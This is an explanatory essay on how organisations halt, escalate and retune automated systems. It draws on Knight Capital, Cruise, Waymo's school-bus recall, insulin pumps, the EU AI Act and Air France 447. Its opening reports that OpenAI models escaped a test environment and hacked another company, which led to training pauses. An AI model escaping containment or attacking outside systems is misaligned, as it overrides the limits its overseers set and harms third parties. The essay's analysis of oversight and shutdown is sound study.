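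At OpenAI, stopping a job is much faster than restarting it. The company can cut off the model output of a research job within 35 seconds of an order, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). After its models broke out of a test environment in July and hacked another AI company, Hugging Face, OpenAI paused some training for two weeks. Fortune (2026) reported in August that the company's largest planned runs of reinforcement learning, a method that trains models by rewarding them, were still on hold. OpenAI assessed individual workloads before letting them resume, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run.

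OpenAI's published rules are clearer about who approves safeguards than about who may order a halt. Under the 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, an internal advisory group recommends safeguards for deploying a model, company leaders approve or reject them, and a board committee oversees the decision. This procedure covers deployment, so it does not show who ordered the training pauses.

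### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital, an American stockbroker, lost over $460 million in 2012 when its automated order router malfunctioned and nobody disconnected it in time. The router followed fixed rules and was not AI in the modern sense, but Knight's staff also had to supervise a machine that acted faster than people do. The US markets regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), described what happened in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

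In the days before 1 August, a technician copied new software to seven of the router's eight servers but missed the eighth. No second technician checked the work. The eighth server still held an old function called Power Peg, and a signal in the new orders would switch it on. Years earlier, Knight had moved the part of the code that signaled to Power Peg when an order was complete, so once switched on, Power Peg kept sending orders to the market regardless of how many shares Knight had already traded.

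An internal system at Knight began sending warnings at about 8:01 a.m. By the time the market opened at 9:30 and the fault began to do damage, the system had sent 97 emails to a group of staff, naming the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Nobody acted on them. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, staff generally did not read them when they arrived, and no one had the job of responding.

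After the market opened, Knight's router turned 212 customer orders into millions of orders, which produced 4 million trades in about 45 minutes. Senior staff noticed almost at once that large positions were building up in one account, but their monitoring tool did not show the account's limit, sent no automatic alerts, and lagged when trading was heavy. The limit was $2 million, but Knight had not connected it to anything that could stop the router. By the end, the firm had unintentionally bought about $3.5 billion of shares and sold short about $3.15 billion.

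Escalation could not have saved Knight at this point, since senior staff already knew that something was wrong. They lacked a rule for when to disconnect. Knight should have stopped the system before trying to fix it, but the technology team searched for the cause while the router went on trading. In one attempted repair, the team removed the new software from the seven servers where it was working correctly, which caused those servers to run Power Peg as well.

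The loss averaged about $10 million a minute over 45 minutes. At that rate, five minutes spent asking for permission would have cost about $50 million. This is only a rough guide, because the trading was uneven and the final loss depended on how share prices moved. Disconnecting the router would also have held up legitimate orders, since it handled about 1% or more of trading in US-listed shares, but a needless five-minute halt would probably have cost far less.

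The SEC concluded that Knight's technology staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market. One of Knight's trading groups already had software that automatically shut down certain strategies when they breached their profit-and-loss limits. Knight had also had a warning in October 2011, when it lost nearly $7.5 million after a trading desk mistakenly used test data to generate live prices. It fixed that system but did not ask whether its other systems could send out erroneous orders. The firm agreed to pay $12 million to settle the case, which the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the market access rule.

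### When stopping is dangerous

Knight could have disconnected its router from the market, but a car in traffic has no equally safe way to stop. On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless car belonging to Cruise, a company owned mostly by General Motors (GM). The Cruise car hit her, stopped, and then drove forward about 20 feet with her underneath.

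Cruise (2024) later published a review of its response by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, with a technical analysis by Exponent, an engineering consultancy. Exponent found that the car's software had misclassified the collision as a side impact. A frontal impact would have triggered an emergency stop. For a side impact, the software instead directed the car to the outermost lane, out of the way of traffic. The car was already in that lane, but a map error kept the software from detecting this. The car reached 7.7 mph before its final stop, 8.8 seconds after first hitting the pedestrian.

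The car stopped at first, then moved again because its designers had judged that a stationary car in the road is a danger. That is often true, but after a car hits a person, moving is usually more dangerous than staying still. Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have known that some kind of impact had occurred and would not have driven on without investigating.

Stopping can do harm in other settings too. A truck that halts in a freeway lane risks a collision, so Aurora's trucks try to pull off the road. A person with type 1 diabetes can become dangerously ill within hours if an automated pump stops delivering insulin, so a safer fallback is a steady preset dose. If a hospital suspends its haemorrhage software, scans return to their ordinary order in the queue, and a patient with a bleed may wait longer. Halting an AI agent halfway through moving a database may leave the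 records split between two places.

In such cases, the system should enter the fallback state first and escalate afterwards. Senior staff therefore need to choose the fallback state for each kind of failure before any incident occurs. Nobody could have weighed the options for the Cruise car in 8.8 seconds. A sensible default would be for a car to stay still after any contact with a person until someone has looked underneath it.

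Operators can also use measures short of a full stop. Bengio and colleagues describe a series of steps for AI agents, from slowing the agent down to pausing it, isolating it and finally shutting it off. They add that whoever controls the agent's environment should be able to reverse what it has done. Halting the half-finished database transfer would then include restoring the original records.

### Cruise's response to the crash

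News of the crash reached Cruise's senior staff quickly, but the company then failed to tell regulators the most important fact about it.

| Time | What happened on 2 and 3 October 2023 |
|---|---|
| 9:29 p.m. | The crash |
| By 11:30 p.m. | Cruise raises the incident to "Sev-0" and pages up to 200 more employees |
| 3:45 a.m. | An engineer tells an online incident channel, with 77 people in it, that the car moved with the pedestrian underneath |
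| 6:45 a.m. | Senior leaders discuss the dragging and leave the company's public statement unchanged |
| 10:30 a.m. | Cruise briefs NHTSA without mentioning the dragging |
| 11:30 a.m. | Cruise briefs California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), again without mentioning it |
| 12:40 p.m. | Engineers present a detailed analysis to senior leaders |

More than 100 employees had heard about the dragging before these briefings. It was described as the "Biggest issue candidly" in notes from a meeting to prepare for NHTSA. Staff still planned to play a video of the crash and wait for questions. A poor internet connection disrupted the video, the regulators did not ask about the dragging, and nobody from Cruise raised it. City officials who saw the video clearly that afternoon did ask about the dragging.

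Cruise sent NHTSA the full video within hours, but the DMV did not get a copy for another ten days and learned of the dragging from another agency. Cruise's first two written reports to NHTSA also left out the dragging. The company had made a paralegal mainly responsible for drafting them. On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's permit to operate driverless cars in the state.

Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and coordination, writing, "There was no captain of the ship." Senior leaders were preoccupied with correcting early news stories that blamed the Cruise car for the original collision. Cruise had a written procedure for serious incidents, but at least one employee told the lawyers that staff abandoned it that night because it was too laborious. The company disbanded its crisis team less than 24 hours after the crash.

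At both Knight and Cruise, warnings reached many people, but none of them had a clear duty to act. Knight's system emailed its warnings to a group, and Cruise's engineer posted his in a channel full of colleagues. An escalation should go to one named person, with a deputy, and that person should know which decisions they must make. For Cruise, those decisions included what to tell regulators and who would tell them.

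Senior executives also decided whether to stop the fleet. At the 12:40 meeting, the safety and engineering teams asked whether Cruise should ground its cars until they were better at detecting pedestrians underneath a car or outside the area immediately around it. Kyle Vogt, the chief executive, and Gil West, the chief operating officer, decided that the data did not justify grounding them, given the cars' overall safety record. Vogt reportedly called the crash an "edge case".

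Their argument had some force, since this was the first time a Cruise car had injured a pedestrian in over five million miles of driving. But the engineers had found a specific weakness that every car in the fleet presumably shared. Cruise could have considered a narrower restriction, such as keeping its cars still after any collision with a person, which would have dealt with the known danger with much less disruption than grounding them all. The two executives also had a strong commercial interest in keeping the cars running. A company could reduce this conflict of interest by letting an on-duty safety officer impose a short fleet-wide stop, which executives could lift only after giving written reasons.

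Quinn Emanuel did not find that Cruise employees had intended to mislead regulators, although it found some evidence that two senior employees were relieved when the DMV failed to notice the dragging. Its finding on intent deserves some caution because the firm's clients were Cruise and GM, and it did not interview the regulators. Smith (2024), in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*, points out that the review covers Cruise's internal discussions at length but none of GM's.

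The review also could not establish exactly what Cruise's remote assistance team saw that evening (Fortune, 2024). According to a Cruise employee's notes from the following week, one remote operator had seen the pedestrian thrown onto the hood and could hear bumps, and another had seen the car already pulling over. Quinn Emanuel learned of these operators only after Cruise had laid off many employees. One declined an interview and the other did not reply. If the notes are accurate, first-line operators may have had an important clue hours before the engineer posted his message.

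### What the EU AI Act requires

Articles 14, 26 and 73 of the EU's AI Act cover much of this subject for high-risk systems, which include many medical and hiring tools. Cars and aircraft come mainly under separate EU safety laws, so these articles do not apply directly to most robotaxis or autopilots.

Article 14 is about design. Its first three paragraphs require that people can effectively oversee a system while it is in use, so as to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The oversight must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context. The provider, usually the developer, can build the necessary measures into the system or specify measures for the deployer, the organisation that uses it. Article 14(4) lists what overseers must be able to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

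- understand the system's abilities and limits, and spot when it is behaving abnormally;
- stay aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

The requirement of a safe state matters for machines such as insulin pumps, where cutting the power could itself do harm. (Article 14(5) adds the rule that two people must confirm certain identifications.)

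Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Dennstädt, Hastings and colleagues (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act* that clinicians cannot oversee or override a system without understanding its limits, so hospitals need to start training them long before the law applies. Deployers must also monitor the system. If they have reason to think that using it as instructed may endanger people's health, safety or fundamental rights, they must suspend its use and inform the provider or distributor and the relevant authority without undue delay. After a serious incident, they must inform the provider immediately, then the importer or distributor and the authorities.

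Under Article 73, the provider must report a serious incident to the authorities as soon as it establishes that its system caused or probably caused the incident. The report is generally due no later than 15 days after the provider or, where applicable, the deployer becomes aware of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider can send an incomplete report first and add to it later. Before informing the authorities, it must not alter the system in a way that could affect a later investigation of the cause.

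The Act does not divide these duties between tiers. In practice, the power to interrupt a system suits front-line operators, because the Act gives it to the people assigned to oversee the system in use. Suspending the system and notifying the authorities are duties of the whole organisation, so they will usually fall to senior staff. Slow escalation is therefore a legal risk, because the notification period may already have started while a report sits in an operator's inbox. Article 26 specifies when deployers must suspend a system but sets no test for when they may resume using it.

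These duties do not apply yet. Dennstädt and colleagues give August 2026 as the date for high-risk systems, but an amendment has since postponed it. As the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), the new dates are 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists as high-risk, such as hiring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices. Hospitals may need the extra time, since only 26% of hospital representatives in an EU study that Dennstädt and colleagues cite felt ready for the Act's obligations.

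## Who may retune the system

After people suspend a faulty system, someone usually has to change it before it can go back into use. Organisations rarely give that job to the operator who noticed the fault. A radiologist may correct reports without access to the software's settings, and a Waymo agent can advise a car but cannot edit its code.

### Four levels of change

People can change what an AI system does at four levels, from a single output to the whole model. The lowest level is an override, and the other three are retuning.

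| Act | What it affects | Example from head CT software | Who usually decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Override one output | One case | A radiologist removes a false finding from a report | First-line operator |
| Adjust a setting within permitted limits | Later cases at one site, or for one user | A hospital moves the probability at which the software flags a scan, within the vendor's range | Trained local staff, often senior |
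| Change thresholds or software for everyone | Later cases at every site | The vendor releases an update | The vendor's engineers and safety managers |
| Retrain or replace the model | Later cases at every site, in ways that are hard to list beforehand | The vendor trains a new model on scans from more hospitals | The vendor, often with a regulator's approval |

The more cases a change can affect, the fewer people are usually allowed to make it. A wrong change affects roughly the number of cases per day multiplied by the number of days before anyone notices. Suppose a hospital scans 50 heads a day, sets the threshold badly and notices after 30 days. The mistake affects 1,500 scans, while a radiologist's wrong override affects one. If the vendor makes the same mistake in an update for 400 such hospitals, it affects 600,000 scans.

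How predictable a change is matters as well as its reach. If a hospital raises the flagging threshold from 50% to 60%, the software will flag only scans it would have flagged before, and staff can rerun last year's scans to count how many more bleeds it would miss. Retraining can change the score of any scan, including kinds nobody meant to affect.

Reach also does not measure how bad each error is. A single wrong override can kill a patient, so a hospital may reasonably want a second opinion before some overrides.

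### Automated insulin delivery

People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose. An automated insulin delivery system combines a glucose sensor, a pump and control software that adjusts the dose every few minutes. Too much insulin can make the patient collapse within the hour, while too little does harm more slowly.

Suppose a patient's pump is set to give one unit of insulin for every 10 grams of carbohydrate. Before a 60-gram meal, it suggests 6 units. She is about to go running, which lowers glucose, so she overrides the suggestion and takes 4. She can also temporarily raise her glucose target, say from 110 to 150 milligrams per decilitre, and the software gives less insulin until the temporary target expires. This changes a setting, but only for a few hours and within the manufacturer's limits.

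At a scheduled review, her clinician may see that her glucose runs high after most meals and change the ratio to one unit for every 8 grams. The same meal now gets 7.5 units, and all her later meals also get a quarter more insulin than before. On many pumps the patient can change this ratio herself, so the clinician's authority depends more on training and agreement than on a lock on the setting. Only the manufacturer issues firmware, the built-in software that controls how the pump responds to sensor readings and which targets a patient may choose.

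The patient knows what she is about to eat, whether she feels ill and whether the pump's tube has come loose. Her clinician doesn't know these things at the time but can see patterns in weeks of readings, for example that her glucose drops at 3 a.m. most nights. The manufacturer knows little about her life but can detect faults too rare for her or her clinician to recognise.

If a firmware fault caused an error in one meal dose in 100,000, a patient who takes three meal doses a day would encounter it about once in 91 years. A clinician with 200 such patients would encounter it about every five and a half months, and would probably blame a miscounted meal. A manufacturer with 100,000 users would see three cases a day, if the pumps uploaded their records and somebody read them.

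The example is a favorable case for tiered control because the patient bears the consequences of her own overrides, which gives her a strong reason to make them carefully. A remote agent who advises a robotaxi does not share the danger faced by the people around the car.

### How a change is approved

Developers usually begin by gathering logged cases that went wrong, along with similar ones that went right, because a correction can easily break something that worked. If a car wrongly drives past school buses that are loading, for instance, engineers also need recordings of parked, empty buses that it was right to pass.

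They then replay the recordings through the new software and compare its decisions with the old ones. Replay works well for CT scans, since the software's output doesn't change the scan. It works less well for cars and insulin pumps, whose actions alter what happens next. If the new software brakes where the old software drove on, the recording cannot show how the driver behind would have reacted. Engineers need a simulation that models those reactions, and its results depend on the model's accuracy. For insulin, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has since 2008 accepted one computer simulation of people with type 1 diabetes in place of animal trials.

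The next step is a staged release, in which the developer installs the change on a small part of the fleet, watches for trouble and then extends it. This limits the damage from a bad change but reveals little about rare errors. By the Austin school district's count, Waymo's cars illegally passed its buses about 1.5 times a week in autumn 2025. If violations occur independently at a steady rate of *λ* per week, the chance of seeing none in *w* weeks is e^(−*λw*). At the old rate, two weeks without a violation would happen only about 5% of the time, so two such weeks are fair evidence that a fix has had some effect. It takes about 20 weeks without a violation to show with the same confidence that the fix has removed at least 90% of them. Both figures assume that every car in the city has the fix; if only a tenth of the cars have it, the waits are ten times as long.

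The usual remedy for a bad release is rollback, or reinstalling the previous version. Rollback also brings back the old version's faults, and it can fail if other parts of the system have changed since. Knight Capital's engineers increased the firm's losses by removing new code from seven servers, so a team should rehearse a rollback before it needs one.

### Changes approved in advance

AI developers want to update their models often, and a regulator's review of each update can take months. In the United States, a predetermined change control plan lets the FDA approve a range of future changes to a medical device together with the device. Congress gave the agency explicit power to do this in December 2022, and the FDA finalised its guidance for AI devices two years later.

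In the plan, the manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, explains how it will develop, test and release them, and assesses their benefits and risks. The vendor of a haemorrhage tool might ask to retrain its model on images from new scanners, on condition that the new version misses no more bleeds than the current one on a fixed set of test scans. If a retrained version passes, the vendor can release it without a new application. If it fails, or if the vendor wants the tool to detect strokes as well, the plan does not cover the change.

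The EU's AI Act draws a similar line using the term "substantial modification". Article 3(23) defines this as a change, made after a system has gone on the market or into service, that the provider did not plan for in the original conformity assessment, the check that a system meets the Act's requirements. The change must also either affect the system's compliance with those requirements or alter its intended purpose. Under Article 43(4), a high-risk system needs a new assessment after a substantial modification. If the system keeps learning in use, changes that the provider determined in advance and documented at the first assessment do not require a new one.

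The Act also discourages some retuning, because under Article 25 an organisation that substantially modifies someone else's high-risk system takes on the provider's legal duties. A hospital probably won't take on these duties by moving a threshold within the range the vendor has had assessed, but it might by retraining the model on its own scans. This is a strong reason to leave retraining to the vendor.

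Both schemes depend on the developer foreseeing which changes could do harm and testing for that harm. For example, an update planned to improve traffic prediction could pass every test in its protocol and still cause a new error if the tests didn't include school buses.

### Waymo's school bus recall

Waymo introduced an error of this kind in 2025. According to NHTSA's recall record, the features that keep Waymo's cars from blocking school buses did not cause this error until a release dated 20 August changed how the software predicts other road users' behaviour. After that, a car that had stopped for a school bus could calculate that it was blocking the bus and drive on while the stop arm was still out.

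Waymo deployed the release broadly in mid-September, and the first known case followed on 22 September. On the same day, a Waymo in Atlanta stopped for a school bus and then drove around it, close to students who were getting off. A media report of that event led the regulator to open an investigation on 17 October (NHTSA, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025). In October, Waymo's engineers noticed a rise in such events and traced the cause. The company's Field Safety Committee ordered a correction on 30 October, outside the normal release schedule, and Waymo installed it in stages between 5 and 17 November. On 2 December, a separate Safety Board decided to declare a recall of 3,067 vehicles that already had the new software.

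This history gives some support to reserving retuning for senior staff. An interaction between two features caused the fault, so finding it took access to the code and to records from many cars. An agent who saw one car set off too early could not have known whether the cause was a bad camera image, a wrong prediction or the rule about obstructing buses. But Waymo's own specialists had introduced the fault, and eight weeks passed between the first known case and the last installation of the fix.

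Waymo also expressed confidence too early. On 5 November it wrote to assure Austin ISD that software updates were in place. Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), a letter to Waymo's lawyers dated 20 November, reports 19 violations since the start of the school year, five of them after that assurance. In one of the five, a car drove past a bus while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road.

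Those five cases are weaker evidence than they seem for the district's conclusion that the updates were not working, because some or all of the cars may still have had the old software. Video of all 19 violations ends on 14 November, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles*, and Waymo did not finish installing the correction until three days later. If the cars did have the old software, Waymo's mistake was to offer reassurance on the first day of a staged release.

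This cannot explain later violations. Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars* reports one on 1 December, and the NTSB lists two more in Austin, on 12 and 14 January 2026. The 12 January violation followed a remote agent's wrong answer, so correcting the car's own reasoning about obstruction would not have prevented it. The recall record also links only 12 citations to the software fault, so the cars may have been passing buses for more than one reason.

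When NHTSA began its review of the recall in November 2026, most of the incidents it had identified dated from after Waymo said the correction was complete, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The correction did not end the problem, but it may still have helped, because the period after it was much longer than the period before and Waymo's weekly mileage doubled between October 2025 and February 2026.

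Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) quotes Waymo's reply that it had received no citations since March. That is roughly 20 weeks of school, excluding the summer holiday. If Austin's cameras were recording as before, going that long without a citation would suggest that violations there had fallen by about 90% or more. It would be much weaker evidence about other cities. Koopman points out that the reports came mainly from Austin because its buses carry automatic enforcement cameras, while reports from Atlanta depended on people happening to see a violation.

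Fleets also respond to penalties differently from human drivers. Pickford, who spoke for the Austin district, told The Texas Tribune (2026) that people tend not to reoffend after a ticket, but that "The Waymos were not learning". A ticket has no effect on how a robotaxi drives until someone at the company changes the software, though a successful change then corrects every car at once. Relying on central retuning makes it urgent to decide what the cars should do until the change arrives.

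### Withdrawing the cars in the meantime

The decision to retune a system is separate from the decision to withdraw it during retuning. On 24 November 2025, Tanya Topka, who directs NHTSA's defects office, asked Waymo separately whether it had stopped or would stop operating at the times the school district had requested, and whether it had developed a suitable fix (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*).

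The district had demanded that Waymo stop its cars from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3:00 to 7:00 p.m. until it could guarantee that they would obey the law. Waymo refused and, according to the district, disagreed with the district's assessment of the risk (FOX 7 Austin, *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*). When Waymo announced the recall in December, it said it believed its recent fixes were sufficient and that it would not suspend service (Axios, *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*, 2025).

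Waymo had reasonable arguments against the demand. It covered more than eight hours a day, including both rush hours, and no developer can guarantee its software. None of the violations had caused a collision, and the cars could still detect and avoid pedestrians as they passed a bus. Waymo's Safety Board also considered how often human drivers pass school buses illegally. Koopman disagrees with the company on this last point, and his rough calculation put Waymo's violation rate at perhaps ten times that of human drivers.

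But on 20 November nobody could have known from driving data whether the correction worked on the road, because Waymo had finished installing it only three days earlier. The company could have limited service for a few weeks without accepting the district's whole demand. Koopman suggests putting safety drivers in the cars, or using the apps that track school buses to keep the cars away from them. Safety drivers seem the better choice, since cars that never meet a bus produce no evidence about the fix. With a person ready to brake, Waymo could have collected evidence at much lower risk to children.

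Waymo has separated the two decisions in other cases. On 20 April 2026, an empty car detected floodwater on a 40 mph road and drove into it at reduced speed. That day, the company restricted service at times and places with a high risk of flooding, according to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). It decided on a recall four days later and was still developing the permanent fix in May. The flood restriction probably cost Waymo much less than giving up service during the school run would have, which may explain why it restricted service after one flooding event but not after the 19 events in Austin.

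Waymo also stopped driving on freeways in May 2026, after its cars had entered closed construction zones. The restriction applied while the company worked on new software, according to NHTSA's *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026). Freeway rides returned gradually from late July. On 5 November three cars entered an active closure on US Route 101, and the next day another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were slowing traffic on Interstate 280 (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*).

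On 11 November, California's DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. Waymo then paused freeway rides in its other markets, though it still tests there with specialists behind the wheel. The DMV will lift the restriction when the company shows that its cars can safely handle construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. The decision to resume therefore belongs to regulators who did not write the fix and do not earn money from the rides.

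Waymo's overall safety record does not show whether a particular fix works. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) gives the company's figure of 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million miles. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that the software and vehicles change constantly, so it is hard to draw firm conclusions from those miles. Many of the miles were driven before the August 2025 release, by cars that did not yet have the fault that made them drive off from school buses.

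### The objection from daily practice

Central retuning is slow, and the people who do it work far from the places where the system fails. In Austin, the school district had the cameras, the bus routes and staff who watched the footage. Hafezizadeh, a district official, told School Transportation News that the cars treated a school bus like a stop sign. They stopped, then set off too early. In December, a month after the fix, Waymo collected data on the district's buses, apparently to improve how its cars recognise the buses' signals.

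Some people with diabetes have taken the objection further and written their own control software, through open-source projects such as OpenAPS and Loop that grew out of patients' impatience with manufacturers. Burnside and colleagues (2022), in *Open-Source Automated Insulin Delivery in Type 1 Diabetes*, randomly assigned 97 people either to an open-source system or to a pump and sensor without automated dosing. Those with the open-source system spent 14 percentage points more of their time in the healthy glucose range. This shows that patients can build a system that works, but the trial did not test whether it works better than a commercial automated one. A patient who rewrites her own pump's software risks only her own health, whereas an Austin operator who edited Waymo's code would put everyone on the street at risk.

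Organisations can use operators' local knowledge without letting them retune the system. Operators can propose changes, attach the cases that prompted them and receive an answer by a fixed date. Someone should check that these proposals reach the engineers. Gaube and colleagues suggest that a compliance officer could monitor communication between front-line operators and developers.

Proposals do not help with cases that arise before the system is changed, so people close to the problem also need some power to restrict its use. California has given such a power to emergency officials outside the companies. Under new DMV rules, they can send a company an electronic request to keep its fleet out of an area, and the cars must leave or avoid it within two minutes, according to California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*. The officials do not need to understand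 the software or wait for a new version. Koopman also proposes that states adopt something like the points system for human drivers, so that repeated violations would force a company to stop operating in the conditions where they occur.

Restrictions can also cause problems. A robotaxi ban around schools may leave a parent without a ride, and an insulin pump that a cautious user has limited too tightly will let glucose climb. One solution is for a front-line restriction to take effect at once and lapse after a few days unless senior staff renew it. This would give senior staff a deadline for examining the problem, but a restriction on a dangerous system could lapse because they were busy. Restrictions on serious hazards should therefore not lapse automatically.

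## The comparison with pilots and autopilots

Airliners are the best-known precedent for supervising a machine in tiers. The argument for copying them runs like this:

1. Autopilots do most of the flying on airliners.
2. Airline flying is very safe.
3. It is safe partly because a graded crew supervises the autopilot, with an airline, a manufacturer and a regulator behind it.
4. AI systems resemble autopilots in the ways that matter for supervision.
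5. Organisations should therefore supervise AI systems in the same way, with first-line operators, senior staff and outside checks.

*Flight rules for clinical AI* (Ong, Merle and colleagues, 2026) makes a version of this argument for medicine. Its authors are mostly eye specialists, joined by staff from Lufthansa's flight safety department. They point out that the death rate among airline passengers has halved every decade, while preventable errors still harm many patients. They add that hospitals have already borrowed surgical checklists from aviation. They suggest drawing principles from aviation without copying its system exactly.

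Few people dispute aviation's safety record, but it is hard to tell how much of it comes from graded crews, because engines, weather forecasts and air traffic control have improved too. The comparison is also weak because AI systems may not closely resemble autopilots.

### What an autopilot does

An autopilot steers an aircraft towards targets the pilots have set, such as an altitude, a heading or a stored route. A separate system, the auto-throttle or autothrust, adjusts engine power to hold a chosen speed. Neither system chooses the destination or decides whether to fly around a storm. Pilots can disconnect the autopilot at any time, and it disconnects itself if it loses reliable data. On the Airbus A330, for example, it disconnects when the measured airspeeds disagree, and the pilots must press a button to switch it back on.

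An airliner normally has a captain, who is in command, and a first officer, or copilot. One pilot flies the aircraft or manages the autopilot, while the other monitors the flight, handles the radio and checks the first one's actions. Either pilot can do either job, so a captain may spend a whole flight monitoring a copilot. The captain's rank matters more when the pilots disagree or face a difficult decision, such as whether to divert.

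Pilots can switch an autopilot to another mode or fly by hand, but only the manufacturer, the airline and regulators can change the software or the sensors. Such changes can take a long time. In the years before 2009, ice crystals sometimes blocked the A330's pitot probes, the tubes that measure airspeed. France's air accident investigation agency, the BEA, describes in its *Final Report on the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) how Airbus and Air France decided to replace one model of probe with another. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) confirmed that the failure was severe but did not make the change compulsory. The first aircraft got its new probes on 30 May 2009, the day before Air France flight 447 left Rio de Janeiro for Paris with the old ones.

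### Air France 447

The flight carried 228 people, including three pilots, a captain and two copilots, so that each could take a turn resting. At about 2:02 a.m. the captain left the cockpit for his break. Eight minutes later the speed readings failed, probably because of ice crystals, and the autopilot disconnected. The copilot at the controls pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed, lost speed and stalled, meaning its wings no longer produced enough lift to hold it up. It fell into the Atlantic and everyone on board died.

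| Time (UTC) | Seconds after disconnection | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 2:10:05 | 0 | The autopilot disconnects |
| 2:10:16 | 11 | The monitoring copilot says that they have lost the speeds |
| 2:10:50 | 45 | He starts calling the captain |
| 2:10:51 | 46 | The stall warning begins to sound continuously |
| About 2:11:42 | About 97 | The captain returns |
| 2:14:28 | 263 | The aircraft hits the sea |

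A senior colleague on call can help only if

*t*(notice) + *t*(reach) + *t*(understand) < *T*,

where the terms on the left are the times needed to notice the problem, fetch the colleague and explain it, and *T* is the time before the situation becomes very hard to recover. On flight 447, the copilot took 45 seconds to call and the captain took about 52 more to arrive. The aircraft had left the range of speeds and angles in which it could fly safely within 60 seconds, so the captain was too late before he had begun to work out what was wrong.

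He also had very little information. He had not seen the events that led to the stall, and the copilots could tell him only that they had lost control and tried everything. The stall warning was confusing as well. It stopped whenever the measured speed fell below 60 knots, so it went silent when the stall was at its worst. The warning started again when the copilot lowered the nose, which was the right thing to do.

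The BEA suggests that the monitoring copilot was so occupied with getting the captain back that he may not have registered the stall warning. Before that, he had noticed that the aircraft was climbing and had asked his colleague several times to descend. The BEA judged these corrections imprecise but sufficient for the short term, so the copilot came closer to saving the flight than the captain did.

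The ranks in the cockpit were also unclear. The captain had not formally named a stand-in. He had implicitly left the role to the copilot who was flying, although the other copilot had more than twice as many flying hours and held a management post at the airline. After the autopilot disconnected, the more experienced copilot began to lead, though neither of them said so. At one point he took the controls, and his colleague took them back almost at once without a word. Clearer ranks might not have saved the aircraft, however. The BEA found no fault in the handover of information that, if corrected, would have changed the outcome.

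The accident shows that having a senior crew member gives little protection when a crisis lasts a minute and that person is elsewhere. One accident cannot show that crews with ranks are useless, since flights on which a captain solved the problem do not lead to accident reports.

### One pilot awake, one asleep

Aircraft manufacturers would like to let one of two pilots sleep during the cruise while the other flies alone. The sleeping pilot would be on call rather than already watching, so research on the idea is a useful test of how much that difference matters. Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025) assessed the idea for EASA in *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, using earlier research, interviews with industry, a large survey and two simulator experiments. They worked through what a lone pilot would have to do in a fire, an engine failure and many other situations.

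*Ancillary Report on Task 4 “Duration of sleep inertia”* (Rutten, Fischer and colleagues, 2025) describes the experiment, in which five crews of two flew an A320 simulator. The first officer rested in the cockpit while the captain flew. In three crews, the captain had to wake the first officer after 67 minutes because the destination airport had closed, and an engine caught fire three minutes later. In the other two, the first officer completed a planned rest, and the same fire broke out 40 minutes later.

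Both groups completed the emergency steps at about the same speed, but one of the three woken pilots judged himself unfit to act, so his captain dealt with the fire alone and found it more of an effort. The researchers had planned for ten crews to fly both versions but had trouble recruiting them. Comparing three crews with two could reveal only a very large difference, so the result is weak evidence that waking a pilot is harmless. The woken pilots also had three minutes to collect themselves before the fire, longer than the crew of flight 447 had before the stall.

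Other research suggests that grogginess after waking, called sleep inertia, can last up to 35 minutes. But if the cabin suddenly loses pressure at 35,000 feet, a sleeping pilot may have only 15 seconds to wake up and put on an oxygen mask.

In the other experiment, in an A350 simulator, a lone pilot handling a medical emergency made a mistake in choosing a diversion airport. The crew corrected it after the resting pilot returned and they worked through the decision together. A colleague can also notice that a pilot is ill. In an older study, pilots pretended to become subtly incapacitated, and their colleagues took about 90 seconds on average to notice. Rutten and colleagues found no sensor that could do as well.

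Researchers studying single-pilot flight concluded that nobody can currently demonstrate that flying with one pilot on duty is as safe as flying with two. EASA came to the same view and wants more research and new technology before it recommends single-pilot operations on large airliners, according to AIN's *EASA pauses its single pilot operations research* (2025). The study could not test whether systems designed to support a lone pilot would make up for the missing second pilot, because the manufacturers had not given the researchers details of those systems. Its conclusion therefore does not prove that single-pilot flight is dangerous.

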